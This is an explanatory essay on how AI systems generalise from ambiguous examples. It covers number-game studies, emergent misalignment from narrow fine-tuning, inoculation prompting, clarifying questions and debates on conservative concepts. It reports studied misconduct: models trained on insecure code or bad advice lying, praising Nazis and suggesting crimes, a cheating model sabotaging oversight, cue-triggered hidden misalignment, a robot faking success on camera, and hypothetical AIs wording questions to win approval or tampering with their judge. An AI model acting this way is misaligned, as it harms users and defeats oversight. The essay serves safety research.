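In 2016, Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published 606 people's answers to the number game, covering 255 sets of one to four examples, and these make the game easy to repeat with machines. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) used the answers to test five language models in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. They also made a version of the game with 500 cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille, for instance, could be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere.

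When given only the examples and a question, most models accepted far too much and didn't move towards the smallest fitting concept as the number of examples grew. In the number game, Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%. GPT-4o narrowed its answers slightly after three or four examples. It had the relevant knowledge, since it scored 0.98 out of 1 on direct questions such as whether a number is even.

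Padmanabhan and colleagues then added facts about each number to the question, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With these facts, GPT-4o narrowed the concept about as much as people do. Showing it two worked examples of reasoning about such properties had a similar effect. The other four models improved less consistently. GPT-4o could evidently choose well among candidate concepts, but it didn't generate them unprompted. Generating candidates is also the hard step in noticing an ambiguity.

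*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) reports the opposite mistake in o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. After one example, o1-mini accepted hardly any number except the one it had seen. Unlike a person's, its concept became broader as it saw more examples, because it began to accept whole rules. By four examples, its answers were about as close to Tenenbaum's model as people's were. Of the simplified versions of that model tested, the one that always picks the smallest rule that fits the examples matched o1-mini best and people worst.

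o1-mini's mistake would be the safer one in an AI that makes burritos, though an AI that accepts only the burrito it has seen isn't much use. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading models are far more capable, so neither mistake should be taken as typical of current systems. The finding more likely to hold for newer models is that language models have no common default. Two models can generalise very differently from the same four numbers, and a change of wording can change how GPT-4o generalises.

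### A narrow lesson can teach a broad trait

In these games the examples are part of the question. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a small set of examples. The unintended concept is then a trait of the model, such as malice, rather than a class of objects it was asked to make. Fine-tuning experiments test how far a model generalises what it learned to situations the examples didn't cover, though they don't test whether it would accept a poisoned burrito.

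Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known case in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The training data contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each of which the assistant answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. After training, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell to 47.4%. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

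Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the original tests, so flawed code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write the code, whereas the original examples make sense only if the assistant means harm.

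The original 6,000 examples fit at least two concepts, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Every example is about code, so none shows whether the assistant should also be harmful when someone asks about history or medicine.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI when they trained models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary one, so the effect isn't just a result of fine-tuning undoing safety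 training.

Most of this data was synthetic, and more realistic training gave weaker results. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

### Why does training find the broad trait?

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Turner's group for the related idea that the broadly misaligned solution may be more stable.

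Wang and colleagues have evidence that the broad trait is easy to learn. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that returned only a score and scored wrong answers higher. A score carries much less information than a written answer, but o3-mini still became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes took on what it called a "bad boy" persona. They suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has. They found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

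In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of persona features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise finds the relevant directions in a model before any harmful training, and proposes that this is why broad misalignment arises so easily.

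This fits the earlier point about vocabulary, that a learner with a single term for "poisonous" could exclude every poison with a short rule. A model trained on thousands of stories about villains may have a very short internal description of "villain". "Careless with Python but decent otherwise" would then be the longer rule, even though it covers fewer cases.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning turns the model into a villain. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed models to be evil, harm didn't fall consistently with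 distance. Keeping the content of the training data but changing its format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer functions, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

These correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. The two accounts could both be partly right, with a villain-like feature producing the harm and similarity to the training data determining how strongly that feature is active. But Li and colleagues found no single direction that controlled the trait in every model. When they took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed a direction learned from insecure code, the model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

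How broadly a model generalises also depends on how long developers train it and at what learning rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. The models mastered the intended task before the broad trait appeared, so even if the broad trait is easier to learn, it doesn't always come first. In most cases, stopping early avoided the trait and kept over 90% of the task performance. With closed models, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

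*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a trait appears inside the training domain with how often it appears outside. The two rates fall roughly on one line, even across the Qwen and Llama families, and training for less time mostly moves a model down that line. When a trait spreads less outside the domain, it is therefore mainly because the model has learned the trait less well.

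The line is straight only on a probit scale, though, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve. Suppose the outside rate always sits three standard deviations below the inside rate:

| Trait inside the training domain | Trait outside it |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 54% |
| 97.7% | 16% |
| 90% | 4% |

With these invented numbers, giving up about two percentage points of the narrow behaviour removes most of the broad behaviour, so both findings could be true. Mukherjee and colleagues also changed the slope of the line by fine-tuning only the later layers of a model. The model still learned the unsafe behaviour well in the training domain but showed less of it elsewhere.

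### Getting a different lesson from the same examples

Tan and colleagues developed inoculation prompting, a method that can change what a model learns without changing the answers it trains on. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the test. The model then replied in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

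Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but almost never became broadly misaligned. Instructions that didn't describe the trait had no such effect, even when they closely resembled one that worked.

So the developer has to guess the unintended concept in advance. In one dataset, the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it produced some emergent misalignment, whereas training on popular tastes didn't. Inoculating against malice worked here too, but few people reading those examples would have guessed that the examples might teach malice.

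Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation and other remedies remove the trait or only confine it. They asked fine-tuned models the usual test questions, then asked them again with a cue that recalled the training data:

| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
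| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | Question framed as class material | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the result of one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 did learn something harmful from the legitimate requests, but showed it only when a question resembled those requests. With the same cue, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

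Another of their datasets contained only recipes, with poison in every fish dish and no others. GPT-4o trained on a version with 20% fish dishes gave no misaligned answers when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes limited the misalignment to fish and the sea, but they couldn't limit it to recipes because the data contained nothing else. Negative examples of burritos have the same weakness.

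Inoculation can also make a behaviour depend on a similar condition. After fine-tuning on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format and mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated the model by training it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often led them to give Hitler's name. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

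Other methods change the training process. Some intervene on a model's internal activations while it trains, and Tan and colleagues mention concept ablation fine-tuning, by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, as an example. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that another activation-based method, persona vectors, cut misalignment by about 95%. A penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs did equally well, but it also stopped the model from learning tasks that differed a lot from what it already did. The paper's preferred remedy was to mix carefully chosen safety data into the training data. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing in the model's reports about itself worked better than either inoculation or mixing in ordinary harmless data, at least for GPT-4.1 trained on the unpopular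 tastes.

A model's earlier training can also affect how broadly it generalises. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one task with no special instructions could make it generalise more broadly from later training, even when the later examples came with instructions that should have kept what it learned separate. Many companies fine-tune models that someone else has already fine-tuned, so they may not know how broadly a model will generalise from their own examples.

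Presentation also matters when the weights stay fixed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful material in the prompts of newer models, either as demonstrations or as documents. On Grok 4.1, financial demonstrations led to misaligned answers 11% of the time, and documents never did. In a smaller test, the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 41% and zero. A demonstration suggests how the model should behave, whereas a document may only be something to read. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers when the material concerned false beliefs, but each answered only about 30 times per format. A model that gave misaligned answers 9% of the time would still give none in about one in twenty tests of 32 answers.

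## Can an AI infer, or ask, which concept was meant?

An AI that can list the concepts its examples fit still has to decide which ambiguities are worth asking about. Soares imagines a learner that has seen labelled examples of happy people and asks about everything its data left open. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy figures need brains.

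The data alone give no reason to prefer a different order, since every happy person in the training set may have had a brain and stood in a light breeze. People see at once that the brain matters more than the breeze, because they already know what people care about.

Active learning's preference for questions that split the candidates evenly is a poor guide here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance that wind matters and would lose 1 point by guessing wrong. It gives only a 10% chance that the figures need brains, but if they do, filling the world with dolls would lose a million points. Suppose also that giving every figure a brain just in case would be worse than taking that risk. Asking about wind then saves half a point on average, and asking about brains saves 100,000. If each question uses 2 points' worth of the programmers' attention, the AI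 should ask about brains and not about wind. The even-split rule would have it ask about wind first.

Some ambiguities need no question at all. An AI that doesn't know whether its user eats meat can make a bean burrito.

The hard part is getting the figure of a million points, which isn't in the labels. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples. He adds that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than breezes, but it would be difficult to design the system to use that data in exactly the right way.

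*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of missing information affect an AI's success at software tasks, then uses the results to train the AI to ask better questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) distinguishes gaps that make a task fail, gaps that lead to a valid but unintended result, and gaps that do no harm. Both can measure these effects directly because they have an independent check of whether the task succeeded. A value learner has no such check, since it still has to learn what counts as success, including whether a world of smiling dolls does.

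### What the choice of examples reveals

Yudkowsky ended his list of possible approaches with "Something something Gricean implication." The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what speakers mean partly by assuming that they are trying to be helpful. The same reasoning applies to examples. A helpful teacher who meant "red object" would have included a red thing that isn't a fruit, such as a fire engine, rather than only a strawberry, an apple and a cherry.

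*Showing versus Doing* (2026) illustrates this with a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers". The examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely as random draws, but a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and colleagues turned the idea into a model of teaching, which *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) summarises in two equations:

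P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_student(concept | example)^α

P_student(concept | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | concept) × P(concept)

The number α sets how carefully the teacher chooses examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit, and when it is very high, the teacher always picks the most revealing one. Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point, and Shafto's group suggests starting with a teacher who picks at random.

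In the fruit example, the teacher chooses one positive example to show from a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. The three concepts start out equally plausible, and α is 1.

1. A teacher who means "red fruit" can only show the strawberry. One who means "red object" can show the strawberry or the fire engine, so a random choice gives each a 50% chance. "Fruit" works the same way with the banana.
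2. A student who sees the strawberry therefore weights the concepts 1, ½ and ½, which comes to 50% for "red fruit" and 25% for each of the others.
3. A helpful teacher anticipates this. For "red object", the strawberry would leave the student 25% sure of the right answer, and the fire engine would leave the student 100% sure. The teacher favours the fire engine by 4 to 1, so shows the strawberry only 20% of the time.
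4. A student who knows that the teacher is choosing this way weights the concepts 1, 0.2 and 0.2.

What the student concludes from one strawberry thus depends on how the student thinks the teacher chose it:

| How the teacher chose the strawberry | "Red fruit" | "Red object" | "Fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the concept (weak sampling) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| At random from the concept (strong sampling) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
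| To help the student | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| To help a student who allows for this | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Further rounds raise the probability of "red fruit" towards 100%. A more careful teacher also raises it, and with α at 2 it would already be 89% in the third row.

The yellow carrot in Yudkowsky's example is harder to explain because it falls outside all three concepts. A helpful teacher who meant "red fruit" would have used a fire engine or a banana as the negative example. The teacher seems to have chosen the three red fruits carefully, but may have chosen the carrot carelessly or meant a concept that isn't on the student's list.

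This kind of inference suits value learning because users want the AI to understand them and so have a reason to choose revealing examples. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one formal version of the idea, in which a person and an AI share a reward but only the person knows what earns it. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) notes that earlier models in which teacher and learner reason fully about each other had covered only a single exchange. A user who corrects an AI over several months can instead choose each example in response to the last mistake.

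### When the teacher wasn't choosing for the learner

Shafto's group tested the model with a rectangle game, in which people try to locate a hidden rectangle from a few points. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes conditions in which people learned from a teacher and a condition without a teacher. Teachers put their points near the corners, and two opposite corners are enough to determine the rectangle. But *Pedagogical learning* (2017) reports that learners had to know that someone had chosen the points helpfully. They did worse when they were given equally helpful points but told that the points were random.

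We should expect this because two random points on a line segment are, on average, a third of its length apart. A learner who believes the points are random will therefore guess a rectangle that extends well beyond them, even though they mark the corners of the actual rectangle.

The opposite mistake is more worrying for an AI with a careless user. If the points are random and the learner assumes they are corners, the guessed rectangle has on average only a ninth of the true area. That error at least makes the concept too narrow, whereas in the fruit example the learner can end up favouring the wrong concept. Suppose the teacher is a greengrocer who means "red object" but has only strawberries and bananas to show. The absence of a fire engine is then not evidence, and the student should give "red object" and "red fruit" a probability of 46% each. A student who assumes that the greengrocer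 could have shown a fire engine gives "red object" only 14%.

So to infer a concept from a teacher's choice of examples, an AI needs to know what else the teacher could have shown, and users seldom write that down. "How did you pick these?" may be one of the more useful questions an AI can ask, since the answer affects what it should conclude from every example.

Treating all examples as random draws isn't a safe default either. *Pedagogical learning* found that the helpful examples people choose come in clusters, which violates the usual assumption that examples are independent. In its proof of concept, adding pedagogical reasoning to an existing algorithm improved the algorithm's performance on people's examples.

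### Guessing the task

Language models usually get instructions along with examples, and both can be ambiguous. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) builds a test from sentences that each have two features. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human subject and an indoor location, so if its correct label is X, X could mean either feature. When the two features vary independently, the chance that both interpretations still fit after n labelled sentences is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 50% after two sentences and about 6% after five.

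In one experiment, people and models saw two sentences whose labels fitted both features, along with an instruction that either named the right feature or replaced its name with "[category withheld]". When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a large model trained on human feedback, came close. Smaller models trained on human feedback did poorly, as did large models without that training.

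When the feature was withheld, nobody could do better than guess, and people generally scored about 50%. But they scored 100% on detecting the word "not". Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable, a bias the models didn't share. People were in effect judging what another person would bother to label, an ability Soares's learner lacks.

A second experiment dropped the instruction and provided up to twenty examples, revealing the correct answer after each guess. text-davinci-002 beat the human participants, who were online contractors, but every model fell well short of an ideal learner that gets everything right as soon as the examples resolve the ambiguity. Fine-tuning on a small number of ambiguous examples greatly improved models that had not been trained with human feedback, even on new tasks, whereas fine-tuning on a control set of unambiguous tasks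 did not. Models therefore seem able to learn to resolve ambiguity from practice, at least in sentences this simple.

### Do language models ask?

Tamkin's models could only guess, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models ask when they can. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The ten models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of them recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but the models nearly always answered when given only the question. The Claude models were the most likely to ask for clarification, but they did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

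Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. Similarly, in value learning, a system with a lot of background material might be less likely to check what its user meant.

It may be too generous to say that these models know when a question is ambiguous, because most of them also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions without understanding them. The models also explained ambiguity differently from people, attributing too much of it to shared names and too little to scope, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" calls for a continent or a battle.

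Newer models ask more often, but the rates vary widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* ran three models through 100 sessions each, giving them incomplete versions of simulated office tasks and a tool for asking the user. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed whatever a question referred to and counted how often five models asked for clarification or declined to answer. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent specifically to ask.

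| Models | What they received | Share in which they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models up to GPT-4.1 | Ambiguous factual questions | about 5% at most |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Incomplete office tasks | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Incomplete office tasks | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | Incomplete office tasks | 52% |
| Five models in *Wrong with Confidence* | Questions with the reference removed | 33.7%, including refusals |
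| The *CLEAT* agent | Vague instructions | 85.6% |

None of the models named in the table is its company's latest, and the rows use different tasks, so they don't measure a trend. Failing to ask wasn't always a mistake, because some of the office tasks may have had gaps that did no harm. The result from *Wrong with Confidence* is harder to excuse. Its five models ranged from 31.7% to 35.9%, and answered 98.3% of the complete questions. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the complete version 97 times and only on the incomplete one 20 times.

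According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents tested on the Noisy-ToolBench benchmark tended to invent missing details for the tools they used instead of asking, and ten models tested on another benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, asked too few clarifying questions and got worse as conversations went on. A burrito-making agent that didn't ask might assume that the customer has no allergies.

The timing of questions also matters, because an agent that asks late may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through.

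A model that often asks questions may still ask poor ones. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that even advanced models asked poor questions about ambiguous programming requests. Models that reason at length before replying wrote better code from complete requirements but weren't much better at clarifying incomplete ones, perhaps because they kept reasoning when a short question would have resolved the ambiguity. A good test also has to count needless questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026) does this by giving agents ambiguous and complete versions of data-science tasks and allowing one question for each.

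Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that telling models to ask wasn't enough. The models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng therefore rewarded questions whose answers help. A separate, frozen model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 80%, the reward is 3 bits. A second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous.

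Training can produce high accuracy without constant asking, as the *CLEAT* agent shows. It correctly judged whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. But Li, Wu and Meng's reward requires somebody to know the correct answer during training. This is easy to arrange for factual questions, but for questions about values, the trainers would have to establish in advance what the user wants. Even then, a model could learn the wrong rule about which unfamiliar cases require asking.

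### Is the difficulty ability or motivation?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic disagreement in a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital page, *inductive ambiguity*. He wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image. An AI with that ability could look at the tank photographs, predict that a person would object to the brightness rule, and see that it should check. The remaining problem is making the AI care about people's preferences, including their preferences about when it should ask.

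A reply objected that this assumes too much. An AI may be using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what it means for a user to "want" something, in which case its basic inductions can't depend on having already solved that problem. The next comment agreed and added that easier inferences can guide harder ones, but that designers have to think hard about how this bootstrapping works and how much they trust the lowest levels.

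An AI can't safely resolve ambiguity about who "the user" is by asking the user, because it doesn't yet know whom to ask. In nearly all of its training data, the person who wants the burrito, the owner of the account and the source of the typed messages are the same, so it could take any of them to be "the user". If it settles on "whatever sends messages through this channel", it might answer its own questions through that channel and count the matter as resolved.

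The evidence from language models mostly supports Christiano's view on ordinary ambiguities. The models in Su and Cardie's study recognised far more ambiguities than they asked about, which Su and Cardie attribute to training that rewards direct answers. That is a problem of motivation in Christiano's sense, and later work has made some progress on it by changing the rewards. The poor questions that models asked in *ClarifyCodeBench* suggest that ability is still part of the problem.

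Language models also change bootstrapping, because they learn the concepts of "user" and "want" from human writing before anyone trains them to be helpful. Those concepts may still fail in strange cases, so the point about the lowest levels still applies. Christiano went further in another Arbital comment, arguing that much of the caution about concepts could be left to the learner if people could build a good enough judge of finished burritos.

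### What a user's answer can't settle

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that, under standard assumptions, free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, proved a similar result for reflection on one's own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that pleases both. An AI could help a user in the same way by asking a question that points out a distinction the user hadn't considered.

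However, answering a thousand questions at thirty seconds each would take a user more than eight hours. An AI can save time by asking broader questions, such as "May the burrito contain anything harmful?", instead of asking about each poison separately. But "harmful" is ambiguous, since it could include very hot chillies or a lot of salt, so the answer to a broad question is itself an example that fits several concepts.

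Users can't answer some questions even when the wording is clear. An AI that makes burritos might ask whether it may use flour treated with potassium bromate, which strengthens dough but which some countries ban over concerns about cancer. Most people have an opinion about cancer but not about potassium bromate, so the AI would learn more by explaining the risk. However, the user would then be relying on the AI's account of the chemistry.

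A question also gives hints, because people interpret questions in the same Gricean way as examples. Suppose the teacher who showed the strawberry, apple, cherry and carrot meant "things you can eat without peeling". If the AI asks, "Did you mean red fruit or red objects?", the teacher may pick "red fruit" as the closer option, and the AI will then reject green grapes. Offering "neither" as an answer would help, but the teacher may still assume that the AI had good reasons for its shortlist.

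The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Shall I keep the filling fresh for longer?" and "May I add a preservative?" could get different replies from the same person about the same burrito. London and Mohseni's agents can't predict which way reflection will move their judgements, but an AI that writes the questions and has a good model of the person answering them may be able to. If its training rewards it for getting approval, it has a reason to choose the wording that gets a yes.

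## Should an AI act on one narrow concept or weigh all the candidates?

An AI can't ask about everything, so it will often have to act while several candidate concepts still fit its examples. It could adopt one conservative concept and make something that falls within it. Or it could keep every candidate, give each a probability, and choose the action that does best across all of them. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this choice in March 2016, in comments on Arbital's page about conservative concepts.

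### Most likely a burrito, or most like a burrito?

Christiano (2016) thought the natural approach was to take a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito. This differs from having the AI learn a single scoring rule for how burrito-like something is and maximize the score.

Suppose that after seeing the strawberry, apple, cherry and carrot, the AI gives "red fruit" a probability of 50%, "fruit" 30% and "red object" 20%. A red plum fits all three concepts, so it is certain to qualify, while a banana has a 30% chance and a fire engine 20%. An AI that maximises this probability would pick the plum, as would an AI that used only the narrow concept "red fruit". Weighing all the candidates doesn't require a definition of "narrow", because the things most likely to qualify are those that fit every candidate concept.

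The two approaches agree here because the AI checks only whether a thing qualifies. Suppose instead that each meaning gives things a score with no upper limit. A plum scores 1 under all three meanings, and a fire engine, being large and very red, scores 1,000 under "red object" and 0 under the others. The fire engine's expected score is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, and the plum's is 1, so the AI makes a fire engine even though it is 80% sure that nobody wants one. A meaning with a one-in-a-million probability would also decide the choice if it gave some object a score above a million.

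Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that maximising the probability was the same as being conservative. He imagined an AI that has seen fresh burritos labelled good and stale ones labelled bad. It might remove every trace of staleness, or go further along whatever dimension separates stale from fresh. If the AI relies on moisture, and its confidence rises smoothly between stale tortillas with 15% water and fresh ones with 30%, it might give an ordinary fresh burrito a 95% chance of being good. If that curve continues, a sodden burrito with 60% water gets over 99.99%, so the AI makes that one.

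Another candidate concept can keep the AI from choosing the sodden burrito, but only if the AI thinks of that concept and gives it enough weight. Yudkowsky's version was "maybe a burrito can't be too fresh". If the AI gives a 10% chance to a rule that also rejects sodden burritos, the sodden one's score falls to about 90% and the AI chooses the ordinary one. If it gives that rule only a 2% chance, the sodden burrito still scores about 98% and the AI chooses it.

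Yudkowsky's other example was an AI that learns how people classify burritos, then shows them a weird object whose appearance makes them certain it's a burrito. Suppose the AI assigns 99% probability to "people would call it a burrito" and 1% to "it is a real burrito". The weird object then scores 99%, while a real burrito that people recognise 98% of the time scores about 98%.

Something similar had already happened on a small scale. Christiano relayed a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that learned to recognise when a block was in a slot and then had to put one there. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot but was actually far away. Christiano recalled that giving the robot its joint positions fixed the problem.

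Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might turn out to be conservative if it could imagine many hypotheses and tried to satisfy all of them. This might differ from maximising the overall probability, which can leave an unlikely hypothesis unsatisfied in order to satisfy the others. He argued for working on narrow concepts partly because he thought engineers might find it easier to build conservatism directly into systems not far beyond human ability.

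### Can a good judge make the learner careful?

In a second comment three days later, Christiano (2016) argued that designers might not need a theory of conservative concepts. He felt hopeless about relying on an AI to extend the word "burrito" to new things as its designers intended. But if the designers have a process they can actually run to decide whether something is a burrito, they only need the AI not to make mistakes about the verdict.

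In the second case, the learner has its own reason to be careful. Suppose it earns a point whenever the judge accepts a burrito. If it is 99.9% sure that the judge will accept a plain bean burrito and 90% sure about a novel design, it can expect to earn more by making the plain one. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can use it to earn a high reward, so Christiano expected ordinary training to produce careful behaviour. This argument concerns the learner's eventual behaviour and doesn't establish how many bad burritos it makes during training.

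The proposal depends on how powerful the judge has to be. Christiano thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito-maker. If the judge evaluates 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources as the maker on each one while increasing total resource use by only 50%. It could also inspect the maker's computations and review each step of a plan before the maker carries it out. Christiano expected that some such strategy would work, but called finding it the biggest open problem for his approach.

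Yudkowsky thought an ideal standard for burritos would probably have to cover all the poisons that people could detect with enough computing power. Generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler to him. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with and that would work even if its builders didn't know about some poisons.

Yudkowsky's worry about unknown poisons seems justified. If the judge can't detect a slow poison, running it on every burrito won't help, and training gives the maker no reason to leave the poison out. A narrow concept still offers some protection, since the example burritos don't contain the poison. Christiano's approach is better at catching faults that people would recognise but didn't think to include among the examples, though checking only 1% of burritos after they are made would miss any faults in the rest.

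Christiano thought it was an empirical question which of these problems a learner could handle by itself. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late, because a learner could seem to have learned a concept perfectly when the test cases were so similar to its training cases that they left the most important assumption untested.

### Averages, vetoes and logarithms

If an AI does keep several candidates, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a user orders 100 items, and the AI may supply any mixture of plums and fire engines, with the scores given above. The rules lead to very different orders:

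| What the AI maximises | Plums | Fire engines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each item qualifies | 100 | 0 |
| Average score over the three meanings | 0 | 100 |
| Lowest score under any meaning | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of the logarithms of the three scores | 67 | 33 |

Under the first two rules, uncertainty alone doesn't make the AI stop. Under the first, the AI makes its best option even if that has only a 30% chance of qualifying, unless the designers set a minimum probability. Under the averaging rule, the AI can take any action whose possible gains outweigh its possible losses, and it does nothing only when doing nothing has the best average.

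Taking the lowest score resembles a proposal by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. Byrnes imagines an AI that, like a brain, assembles each plan from familiar pieces and has a separate reward prediction for each piece. The designers choose how to combine the predictions. If they take the maximum, a plan is attractive when any piece of it is, but if they take the minimum, every piece must be attractive. Under the minimum, the AI would never be attracted to filling the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure, Byrnes's example of an idea that fits some of its values and horribly violates others.

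Byrnes's pieces are parts of a plan, not rival meanings of a word, so an ordinary drawback can also trigger the veto. Suppose feeding the user scores +8 and spending the user's money scores −1. The minimum is −1, so an AI that scores doing nothing at zero never buys any food. A cut-off of −2 would allow the purchase and still block a plan that serves spoiled chicken, which scores −9. Byrnes acknowledges the problem of setting this cut-off, since a bad choice either stops the AI from doing anything or misses important dangers.

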